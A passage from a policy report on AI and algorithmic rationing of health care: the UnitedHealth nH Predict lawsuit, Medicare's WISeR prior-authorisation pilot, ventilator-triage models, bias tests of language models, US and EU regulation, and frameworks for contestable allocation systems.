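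In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let some of the claims proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, but no court has decided who is right. The remaining claims are about a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Whether or not nH Predict was accurate, the plaintiffs could win by proving that the company broke this promise, and could lose if doctors really made the decisions.

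The plaintiffs need UnitedHealth's internal documents to prove their case. UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused in September 2025. UnitedHealth then opposed the plaintiffs' wider requests in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, largely favored the plaintiffs. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's account, describes the order as giving them broad access to records of how the insurer processed claims with AI.

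This took more than two years. In May the court postponed the deadlines for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence against their claim for the extra premium they say members paid for a service they didn't get (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs had asked the court to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026). Estates had already brought the claims of three of the other seven named plaintiffs. A judgment could still compensate these patients' families, but it would come too late to give the patients more time in a nursing home.

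### Few people appeal, and most who do win

Official figures show the same pattern as the lawsuit, though less extreme. The inspector general of HHS reported in 2018 that patients and providers had appealed only 1% of Medicare Advantage denials between 2014 and 2016, and that insurers had reversed 75% of the appealed denials. KFF, a health research organisation, found that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment) in 2023. People appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

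For every 1,000 refusals, 117 led to an appeal, and about 96 of those appeals succeeded. The other 883 refusals stood because nobody challenged them. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some win only because they send a missing document, so we can't assume that 80% of the unchallenged refusals were also wrong. But if just one in ten of them was wrong, that would be another 88 patients, almost as many as won on appeal.

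The same reasoning applies to the plaintiffs' 90%. Because so few people appealed, it would not mean that nH Predict was wrong nine times out of ten. To find the tool's error rate, researchers would have to review a random sample of denials, including those patients accepted. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, want more transparency about how such tools approve or deny claims, and want appeals to be less of a burden on patients and doctors.

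### Medicare's trial of AI reviews

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model covers more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, and is due to run until the end of 2031. In each state, a technology company reviews the requests, and CMS encourages these companies to use AI.

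Medicare's coverage criteria stay the same. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that software can't refuse a request without review by a human clinician. Doctors can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. CMS also planned to exempt doctors who had submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% approved.

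The most controversial part is how the companies are paid. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS takes what Medicare usually spends on the service in that area, subtracts a discount for claims Medicare was already refusing, and pays the company 25% of the rest. The company's quality score can then reduce the payment by up to 10%.

If a treatment usually costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 5%, a refusal earns the company 25% of $1,900, which is $475, or $427.50 if it has the worst quality score. An approval earns nothing. CMS pays only once per patient for each service and takes the money back if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. But if three in ten doctors give up after a wrongful refusal, a company with the worst score would still earn an average of about $128 per wrongful refusal, minus the cost of reviewing resubmitted requests.

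CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes other safeguards. The agency audits decisions and can withhold pay from a company that performs badly or remove it, which would cost the company far more than the 10%. These safeguards depend on how often CMS audits and whether it acts on what it finds. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that when CMS paid auditors a share of what they recovered, their denials led to a large backlog of appeals.

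### What happened in the first months

Use of the services fell quickly. Researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Brown compared the six states with the rest of the country and found 15% fewer steroid injections and about 20% fewer of the other services in the first half of 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* also reports no such fall in services CMS had planned to include but left out, which suggests that WISeR caused the decline. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, perhaps because doctors learned how to get approval.

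The study can't show whether the treatments patients didn't get were unnecessary, which Hannah Neprash, its lead author, calls "the key question we can't yet answer" in Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The 15% fall could be a success, since some of these procedures help few patients, or it could mean that people in pain gave up waiting.

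Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS show that some requests took a long time to answer, and one went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington State, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything until it was. A patient's chances of approval therefore depended partly on which company covered her state. In Texas, companies approved about 62% of requests at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals, according to Washington Post figures in Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If those figures are right, physicians overturned more than half of the first refusals.

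CMS noticed many of the problems itself. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, Arizona's had sent no decision letters, and Washington's had sent some that were blank or incomplete. Two of the companies blamed technical trouble and a rushed start, and said they had fixed most of the problems. CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. But in a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, published in the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office, hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

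### An appeal that comes after the treatment

WISeR's rules require better explanations for patients than Idaho gave. A refusal letter must explain the decision in detail, and the patient gets a copy. Her doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. That should fix many mistakes, though the doctor can't respond to the reasons for a refusal if the letter doesn't give them.

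A formal appeal is harder to get because it becomes available only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. The doctor must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk a bill for thousands of dollars will probably forgo the procedure, which leaves no denied claim to appeal, and the company keeps its fee. Olive could keep her attendant while she disputed Arkansas's decision, but a WISeR patient has to get the treatment and risk the bill before she can appeal.

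Appeals would also reveal little about the AI. In a June letter, lawmakers including Representative Suzan DelBene asked CMS for each state's refusal rates, appeal rates and waiting times (Representative DelBene's office, 2026). Those figures could show whether one company refuses far more than the others. Testing a company's software for errors or bias would also require the model and a sample of its decisions, but EFF says little is known about how the companies' systems work.

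Opponents have also attacked how CMS introduced the programme, as the claimants did in Arkansas. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The decision didn't stop the programme, but it let senators force a vote on repeal, which failed 50 to 46 in July. In June a House committee had voted unanimously to cut off the programme's funding, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, but Congress left the cut out of the temporary spending law it passed instead. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again in the next spending bill.

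## AI in triage: what has been tested and what the law requires

Committees chose the cut-offs and points in most state triage plans. Researchers have since used computers to derive triage rules from patient records and tested those rules in simulated shortages. They have also tested language models, the technology behind chatbots, on emergency cases. Most of this research checks for bias by race or sex rather than disability. American and European lawmakers have written rules for such tools, but the rules give patients different rights.

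### A learned rule that staff can read

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at Montefiore hospitals in New York in spring 2020. About two-thirds of them died. The researchers wanted a rule that staff could apply under stress and the public could debate, so they limited the model to decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions.

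The researchers used a computer to choose questions for each of the three points at which New York's plan assesses patients. The program searched for the decision tree with the lowest expected penalty, where a death counted as 100 points and a survival as 1. Penalties rose by 10% for each further period on a ventilator, to discourage long use. The researchers chose these numbers, but a wide range of other values produced the same trees.

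Under the tree based on SOFA alone, patients who start with a score of 11 or more don't get a ventilator. At reassessments, only patients with a score of 10 or more can lose theirs to someone else. The invented pneumonia patient, with a score of 8, would keep her ventilator at 48 hours even if she hadn't improved, whereas under New York's rules she would move to the lowest group.

The team then simulated a shortage with 180 ventilators, when the hospitals had used as many as 253 at once. Almost everyone refused a ventilator was assumed to die:

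| Rule | Deaths | Deaths caused by the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York 2015 | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Learned tree, SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Learned rule with no limit on complexity | 568.5 | 25.5 |

New York's rule saved only two or three more people than first come, first served. More than 40% of the patients it refused at the start had survived in real life, compared with 33% of all patients, so at that step it did worse than chance. This may be partly because the team modelled the plan as refusing ventilators to patients with a SOFA score of 0. New York assumes these patients don't need one, but everyone in these records had needed one.

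The learned tree cut the deaths caused by the shortage by about a fifth compared with New York's rule. But the researchers tested it on the same 807 patients they had used to build it, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. Adding age to the tree led to more deaths, although age predicted death better than SOFA in most larger studies. This is probably because 807 patients are too few to divide into many groups, as the team acknowledged.

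### A neural network with a fairness reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses more detail but is harder to interpret. Each day, a neural network selected which of the patients who needed ventilators would get one, based on 38 facts about each patient, including vital signs, the parts of the SOFA score and chronic illnesses. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes decisions in a simulation, receives points for good results and adjusts itself to score higher.

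The records covered 11,773 intensive care admissions in one health system between March 2020 and January 2023. Only 12% of the patients had COVID-19. The team trained the network on 5,455 earlier admissions and tested it on 5,271 later ones, which is a fairer test than using the same patients for both.

The network gained a point when a patient left hospital alive and lost one when a patient died or was refused a ventilator. It also lost a tenth of a point for each ventilator in use each day. A final penalty applied if the racial mix of patients who got ventilators differed from that of patients who needed them:

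Penalty = 1,000 × the sum over racial groups of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a group's share of the patients who need ventilators, and q is its share of those who get them. Suppose Black patients are 15% of those who need a ventilator but 10% of those who get one, and everyone else forms a single group. The penalty is 1,000 × (0.15 × ln 1.5 + 0.85 × ln 0.944), or about 12 points. Turning a death into a survival adds 2 points, so the network loses about as many points from this gap as from six avoidable deaths.

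These are the results with 40 ventilators, when demand peaked at 85. Most days were less busy, so even a lottery could treat three-quarters of patients:

| Rule | Lives saved per 100 that enough ventilators would save | Black patients treated | White patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| SOFA bands | 80.9 | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| SOFA, chronic illness and age | 82.0 | 74.3% | 78.8% |
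| Network without the racial penalty | 84.8 | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| Network with the racial penalty | 85.4 | 80.0% | 82.8% |

Without the penalty, the network saved more lives than SOFA but had a racial gap more than twice as large. One possible reason is that Black patients averaged 5.9 days on a ventilator, compared with 4.3 for white patients, and giving ventilators to patients who need them for less time can save more people. Adding the penalty removed most of the gap without reducing the number of lives saved.

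But equal shares don't show that a rule treats patients with equal chances equally, as Miller's team pointed out about an earlier study. The network also keeps a running count of patients by race, so a public hospital that used it would risk the kind of lawsuit New York faced over its COVID-19 drug guidance.

### What the simulations leave out

As in the earlier simulations, both teams had to guess what would happen to patients refused a ventilator. Li's team mostly assumed that they would all die. Under that assumption, with daily reassessment, allocating by the network saved 90.5% of lives and allocating by SOFA saved 87.7%. When the team assumed that only one in ten refused patients would die, the figures were 96.4% and 95.9%. The network's advantage therefore depends heavily on how many people would survive without a ventilator, which can't be determined from the records.

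Like the hypothetical model in Alabama, the network could also learn the effects of doctors' past decisions, and retraining could make this worse. Li and colleagues suggest that hospitals could start a crisis with existing rules and then use the new data to improve on them. But if the existing rules had refused ventilators to people with dementia, many of those patients would be recorded as deaths in the new data.

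A rule that works in one hospital may also fail in another. Li's team tested a version of the Montefiore decision tree on their own patients, and it saved 76.2% of lives, barely more than a lottery. The tree was based on data from COVID-19 patients at the height of the first wave, while most of Li's patients had other illnesses. Li's network has not been tested in a second health system, and the team had to train a separate version for each possible number of ventilators.

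### Neither team checked the results by disability

Grand-Clément and colleagues included dementia in the data the computer could use, but their fullest tree used only SOFA, age and body mass index. That tree is still unfair to disabled people because it relies on SOFA. Carla, who has never spoken, always has 2 SOFA points for her brain. If her other organs added 9, her total would be 11, and she would not get a ventilator under the SOFA-only tree.

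Li's network uses dementia and paralysis as inputs. The team reported results separately for the 479 Asian patients in the records, and could also have calculated how often the 1,091 patients with paralysis of the legs or one side of the body got ventilators. That result would have needed careful interpretation, since some of these patients may have been paralysed by a recent stroke that also threatened their lives. But it would have shown whether paralysed patients got ventilators at a different rate from other patients.

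The incentive to prefer short stays is a particular concern for people who recover slowly because of a disability. Utah's revised guidelines forbid hospitals to consider how long a patient will need treatment. A hospital there could not comply just by deleting one input, because the network could infer the likely length of stay from the remaining inputs.

### Changing one detail in an emergency case

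Researchers can test a language model more directly than they can test a real hospital, by changing one personal detail in a patient's case, keeping the medical facts the same and seeing whether the answer changes. In the largest of these tests, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

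Some of these labels could move a patient up a queue rather than down. That is still unfair to someone equally ill who gets pushed back, and an unnecessary invasive procedure can harm the patient who gets it. But the models made recommendations for one patient at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would ration a scarce treatment.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests five models on emergency triage. The researchers took 9,346 cases based on real emergency visits, made a second version of each with the patient's gender swapped, and collected 374,275 ratings. They chose the new names from the same racial group so that the swap wouldn't also suggest a different race. They found that a model could be well calibrated for men and women separately and still rate the same case differently when the gender changed. The usual tests of SOFA, which compare groups of real patients, could miss such a bias.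 The study measured calibration against hospital admissions, which are doctors' decisions and may reflect their biases.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning did. That could be an advantage in a surge, since missing tests distorted the ranking in the New York simulation. They also tested for bias by combinations of sex and race. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies the one-detail test to models that hospitals could run themselves. Biases differ between models, so a hospital would need to test the particular model it planned to use. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, one recommended less pain medication for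 women and more transfers for uninsured patients.

A similar test for disability would be harder to design, because a disability can be a medical fact as well as a personal detail. One version could add to a pneumonia patient's record that she has used a wheelchair since childhood for a reason that doesn't affect her lungs. This should not change her priority. Another version could give Carla's coma score of 11 with and without a note that she has never spoken. The note should change her priority, because it shows that her brain is working as usual. A model that ignored every mention of disability would fail this second test, even though it would pass the first.

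Bias can also enter a deployed tool through its prediction target. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026), a coalition of American national organisations, describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra help managing their health by predicting the cost of their care as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients had received less care at the same level of illness, so their care had cost less. The algorithm therefore overlooked many who needed help, and would have done so even if it had predicted cost perfectly.

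### The US rule on decision tools

HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) implements Section 1557, the health care discrimination law. One part of it, 45 CFR 92.210, covers any "automated or non-automated tool" that a federally funded health provider or insurer uses to support clinical decisions, so it applies to a paper SOFA chart as well as a neural network. HHS's examples include a crisis-standards flowchart and the old kidney formula that adjusted for race. The rule also covers insurers' prior authorisation tools, but not billing or scheduling software unrelated to clinical decisions.

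Hospitals have three duties under the rule:

- They must not discriminate through these tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This duty applied from 5 July 2024.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. This duty and the duty to identify tools took effect on 1 May 2025.

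What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and resources. HHS also considers whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended and has a process for evaluating tools. It did not require any particular fix, so a hospital could, for example, stop using the race-adjusted kidney formula or justify an age input by showing a sound clinical purpose. HHS regards race as much more suspect than age, which may help states that want to put age back into their triage forecasts.

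A hospital that used Li's network would clearly have to identify it, since its inputs include age, sex and dementia. Whether a hospital would have to identify SOFA is less clear, because none of its six parts is meant to measure disability. But HHS tells hospitals to look into any tool they know, or should know, could discriminate, and it has publicly named crisis standards as a risk, so a hospital would struggle to claim it didn't know about the problem.

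Hospitals' duty to identify tools doesn't extend to every tool that measures a protected characteristic indirectly, because HHS thought there were too many possible proxies. If a model inferred dementia from a prescription, the general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might have no duty to look for the problem until someone pointed it out.

### What the rule does not give patients

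Commenters asked HHS to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use and what data the tools rely on. They argued that patients otherwise couldn't know whether a hospital had broken the rule. HHS refused, saying that disclosure would be costly, that tools change often and that developers may not share this information even with hospitals, though it called disclosure good practice. A patient can ask for her medical record, but it will show that a tool was used only if someone recorded its use.

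The rule also gives the patient no right to appeal a score before a hospital acts on it. She can complain to OCR, which investigates case by case and can open reviews on its own.

The rule still applies after a recent court case on a different subject. In October 2025, a federal court in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* struck down parts of the regulation that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, HHS listed the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirmed that the others remain in force. HHS (2026) also announced that the regulation's "core protections" were still in effect.

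The 2026 notice confirms that the rule is still law, but it is uncertain how actively OCR will look for violations. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology, whose members use many AI tools, warned that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised the department. It said these changes made the government's intentions less clear.

### The EU AI Act

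The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the triage of patients in emergency health care as a high-risk use of AI. It also lists deciding, for a public authority, whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, including health care, or whether to reduce or withdraw them. An AI version of Arkansas's home-care formula would probably fall into the second category if a European authority used it.

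Developers of high-risk systems must assess and manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Hospitals and authorities that use such a system must assign trained staff to oversee it and tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them. Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

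Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Section 92.210 gives American patients neither this right nor the right to be notified. But the right to an explanation doesn't include a right to appeal, and the Act doesn't require a hospital to hold a ventilator while a patient waits for the explanation.

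The Act is also narrower than the American rule in that it covers only systems that infer their outputs from data or other inputs, not simple calculations that follow rules written entirely by people. Ranking patients by adding up their SOFA points would probably fall outside it, even if this were less accurate and more biased than using a learned model. The Act also doesn't specify who should be treated first, so it can't serve as the triage law that Germany still lacks.

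These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The August 2026 date applies to hospitals unless the delay became law before then.

### What disability organisations want

DREDF's *Disability Bias in Clinical Algorithms* (2023) asks for more than either law requires. DREDF wants hospitals to disclose algorithms before using them, because most advocacy groups lack the technical skill to detect them. It wants appeals to examine the tool as well as the patient's facts. It also wants hospitals to collect better data on disability from patients who volunteer it. This may be its most useful demand, because without such data researchers can't test whether a tool disadvantages disabled patients.

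The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities made similar requests to HHS in February 2026. The Arc and Justice in Aging, which had challenged the triage plans in Alabama and Idaho, were among the signatories. They argued that AI works by finding typical patterns, which many disabled people do not fit. For example, a camera that looks for signs of returning consciousness may misread someone with facial scars or unusual eye movements. The coma scale also mis-scores Carla's speech, but a nurse who knows her can spot the error.

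The consortium also pointed to a less obvious error, in which a model attributes the results of poor care to a patient's condition. Records may show that people with a certain condition do badly without showing whether they had accessible equipment or enough time to explain their symptoms. Better care might remove the difference in outcomes, but a model trained on the old records would still predict it.

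Both groups doubt that putting a person in charge is enough. DREDF warns that people tend to defer to a computer, especially when the stakes are high. The consortium therefore wants independent medical judgment from someone with no conflict of interest, rather than a "human-in-the-loop" who simply approves the output. The consortium's letter is not hostile to AI, and cites a survey in which 62% of disabled people were interested in AI for health, though most didn't trust how it is used now.

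### The case for AI over simple scores

Developers can answer that the states' untested SOFA rules were not safe either. A learned model can use more information, update its forecast every day and compare everyone waiting for the same machines. Developers can also set a fairness goal and measure the result before the model affects any patient, as Li's team did for race.

This is a good argument for testing learned models and including disability in the tests, but a weaker argument for replacing a readable rule with an opaque one. In the Montefiore simulation, the SOFA-only tree achieved about 60% of the unrestricted policy's improvement over New York's rule just by changing the cut-offs, which a family could read and a lawyer could challenge. But the tree's poor result in Li's hospitals shows that even a simple rule needs to be tested again for each new disease and group of patients.

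## What makes an allocation system legitimate and open to challenge

A hospital could retest its triage rule for every new disease and still give the patients it turns away no reason to accept the result. The cases differ in who wrote the rule, who could see it and what an objection achieved:

| Case | Prediction target | Who set the rule | Public? | Tested before use? | Who could object, and when | Remedy |
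|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama ventilators, 2010 | Survival and functional recovery | State | Yes | No known test | Advocates, before any rationing | State disavowed the plan within 15 days |
| Pennsylvania ventilators, 2020 | Survival now and over five years | State, using the Pittsburgh model | Not at first | No known test | Advocates, before any rationing | State dropped its list of conditions but kept points for life expectancy |
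| New York ventilators, 2015 | Short-term survival | State task force | Yes | No | Patients, on technical grounds; ventilator users, in court | None, as the court dismissed the case |
| Utah ventilators, 2020 | Short- and long-term survival | State | Yes | No known test | Advocates, before any rationing | Hospitals must adjust scores for disability |
| Idaho ventilators, 2021 | Survival, including life-shortening illness | State | Yes | No known test | Advocates, during the surge | State replaced its age tie-breaker in about seven weeks |
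| Germany, 2022 | Short-term survival, judged by doctors | Federal parliament | Yes | No score to test | Doctors, in court | Court struck down the law, with no replacement yet |
| US kidneys | Kidney function | Laboratories and OPTN | Yes | No evidence for the stated reason for the race term | Hospitals had to apply on patients' behalf | OPTN restored lost waiting time |
| UK livers, 2018 | Survival gained over five years | NHS Blood and Transplant | Mostly | Outsiders measured the age effect later | Patient groups, but no individual appeal | New score for cancer patients; age effect remains |
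| Arkansas home care, 2016 | Care a person would use | State | No proper notice | Faults emerged in use | Claimants, at hearings and in court | Court struck down the rule, but another algorithm followed |
| Idaho home care, 2011 | Cost of care | State | Only after a lawsuit | State couldn't explain regional differences | Claimants, at hearings and in court | Court stopped the cuts; new formula unfinished |
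| UnitedHealth nursing care | Length of stay | Insurer's subsidiary | No | Unknown | Patients, after a refusal | Case continues |

In most of these cases, nobody is known to have tested the rule on the groups it would rank before it took effect. Organisations and groups of claimants won nearly all the changes, because a single patient could rarely do more than correct her own record. The cases differ most in what a remedy could restore. OPTN could give back waiting time and Idaho could give back money, but a state can't provide any remedy to a patient who has already died without a ventilator.

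Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems, including the Arkansas, Idaho home-care and UnitedHealth cases. People tended to win some remedy when the harm was well documented and they could trace it to a particular institution's decision. Four disputes, including one over Stanford University's algorithm for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, ended within the year they began, and in each the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. Alabama was in a similar position, since it already had newer standards when advocates attacked the old ones, but the UK liver service must first agree on what should replace its five-year limit.

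Institutions also used similar defences. Arkansas officials pointed out that some people had gained hours of care, although nearly half had suffered substantial cuts. Idaho called its formula a trade secret, so the claimants argued about fair procedure instead. They won, but the state hadn't fully carried out the settlement by 2026. Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had attracted public attention, so their study can't show how often people succeed.

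### Accountability for reasonableness

Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, began with the problem that fair-minded people disagree about rationing. Some would give more priority to the worst-off than others would, and no agreed principle settles whether Ann or Ben should get the last ventilator. Daniels, a philosopher, thought people could more easily agree on a fair process. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update, give four conditions for one:

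- Publicity: decision-makers must publish the grounds for their decisions. Idaho's budget formula failed this condition, and so did a draft triage protocol in Ontario. Zhu, Brenna and colleagues (2022), in *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks*, report that the draft was already guiding care when the public learned of it from a news article.
- Relevance: the reasons must be ones that people looking for fair terms can accept as relevant to meeting health needs. A patient's chance of surviving pneumonia qualifies. Alabama's interest in "functional recovery" is much harder to defend.
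- Revision: decision-makers must be open to new evidence and arguments, and people must have a way to challenge them. New York let families dispute an error in a score but not the choice of score.
- Enforcement: someone must make sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions. None of the 26 early state ventilator guidelines explained how the state would check what hospitals did.

Daniels and Sabin add that decisions must not be discriminatory. A committee that openly debated and voted to exclude people with Down syndrome would still have acted unjustly.

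Badano (2017) argues in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that the relevance condition rules out too little. Almost any criterion has some bearing on value for money, so a committee could let the total health benefit override most individual claims. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but in rationing, the loss and the gain go to different people. Badano also objects that the framework has no rule for weighing conflicting values, so committees must rely on intuition, which custom and vested interests can influence.

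Other critics want the public involved at every stage and would consider every kind of reason, judging each on its merits. Rid notes that Daniels's wider theory of justice offers little practical guidance when resources are especially scarce, so allocation decisions then depend mostly on the process.

A fair process can produce a bad rule, but it makes the rule easier to correct. The Pittsburgh points for life expectancy, for example, were public and clearly relevant to doing the most good, so the framework gave no strong reason to reject them at the start. But critics could read them and object, and the designers dropped the five-year points within about a year.

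### Research on contestable AI

Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers study a similar problem under the name contestable AI. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes Alfrink and colleagues, who define contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". People should thus be able to object both while developers are building a system and after it has ranked someone. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) lists five features that help: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, a way to request intervention, and tools for outside scrutiny. The list came from a review of earlier research, and nobody had validated the framework when *Contestable Camera Cars* appeared.

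A common kind of explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the loan if she earned $5,000 more. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) find this an inefficient way to expose errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people use the model to test a limited number of their own what-if questions. Sarah Meredith, the liver patient, did much the same with a web calculator.

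Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanations can show that a model errs somewhere near a person's case, but not that it was wrong about that person. They name three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision: incorrect information, such as a miscopied platelet count; missing information that would change the result, such as the fact that Carla has never spoken; and a conflict between equally well-supported models.

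The choice of base year in the UK liver score greatly changed how often cancer patients ranked first, and neither year was obviously correct. Evidence that the other year would have ranked a different patient first is not enough reason to reverse a decision, because the original patient would then lose the liver for an equally arbitrary reason, so it would be fairer to treat the two patients as tied.

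### One decision, the model or the values

*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders, notes that people may contest a single output, a decision based on it or the whole system. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to a decision-maker's values. In rationing these matter too much to omit:

| What someone challenges | Example | Evidence needed | Who should answer, and when |
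|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Did staff count Carla's lifelong lack of speech as brain failure? | Facts about one patient | A reviewer on duty, within minutes or hours |
| The model | Does SOFA overstate Black patients' risk of death? | Records of thousands of patients | Independent testers and a regulator, before use and regularly afterwards |
| The values in the rule | Should Ben's shorter life expectancy count against him? | Moral and legal arguments, with estimates of who gains and loses | Lawmakers or another accountable public body, before an emergency |

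Many systems, like Paul's hearing in Idaho, accept only challenges to individual decisions. Experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) said that an individual appeal mainly serves one person's interests and can't repair an unfair policy, and they preferred collective challenges such as class actions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) describes similar proposals, made partly because an AI system is likely to harm people as members of a group.

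The burden of proof should differ too. Huang and Grote say that the person affected must find the error in the decision about her, while developers and the institutions that use a model must show it is reliable. That division suits triage because Carla's sister knows that Carla doesn't speak but can't be expected to calculate SOFA's AUROC.

Even a very accurate model doesn't settle the argument about values. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a chosen problem from the reasons for choosing that problem. If NHS Blood and Transplant could predict five-year survival perfectly, it would still owe Maya a reason for not counting any years she might live beyond that.

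### Requirements for an AI allocator

The cases support nine requirements for a system that rations care:

- State the prediction target and defend it. The UK liver service used five years because it had five years of data. In Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023), *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, a review of 75 papers, only about a third considered ethical issues in choosing a goal.
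- Test the system before use on the kind of patients it will rank, and report results by race, sex, age and disability. SOFA did worst among patients about to go on a ventilator, and neither team that trained a ventilator model checked its results by disability.
- Adjust for disabilities that distort the inputs, using a published method. Utah required adjustments but announced no formula.
- Publish the inputs, the model's test results and the allocation rule, which Idaho's claimants had to sue to see.
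- Give affected people several seats when drafting the rule. Pennsylvania's disability agency asked to take part and later learned of the plan from the news. Daniels discusses a study of two committees on new medical technologies, in which the only lay member of one was less effective than the three on the other.
- Log every forecast, ranking, override and reason. UnitedHealth's patients spent more than two years fighting for records.
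- Tell patients when scarcity affects their care, and offer a quick check of the facts. Some families in the pandemic never learned that a hospital was rationing.
- Restore the lost good where possible, without waiting for a complaint, as OPTN did with waiting time.
- Give an outside body the power to inspect and suspend the system. Without OCR, Alabama's advocates would have needed a lawsuit.

### An invented intensive-care system

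Suppose a hospital group with 40 intensive-care beds builds a model to allocate them in the next surge. The model forecasts each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive with and without an intensive-care bed, and the patient with the largest difference gets the next free one. The group publishes what the model predicts, its inputs and the ranking rule, and logs every forecast. It also tells families about the shortage and gives them a number to call.

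This target is better than SOFA's because it would put Frank, who gains 55 percentage points from treatment, ahead of Erin, who gains 30. The group also uses 2,000 past patients to test the model's forecast of survival with a bed. The model predicts 400 deaths, which matches the actual number, and its accuracy is similar across race, sex and age groups.

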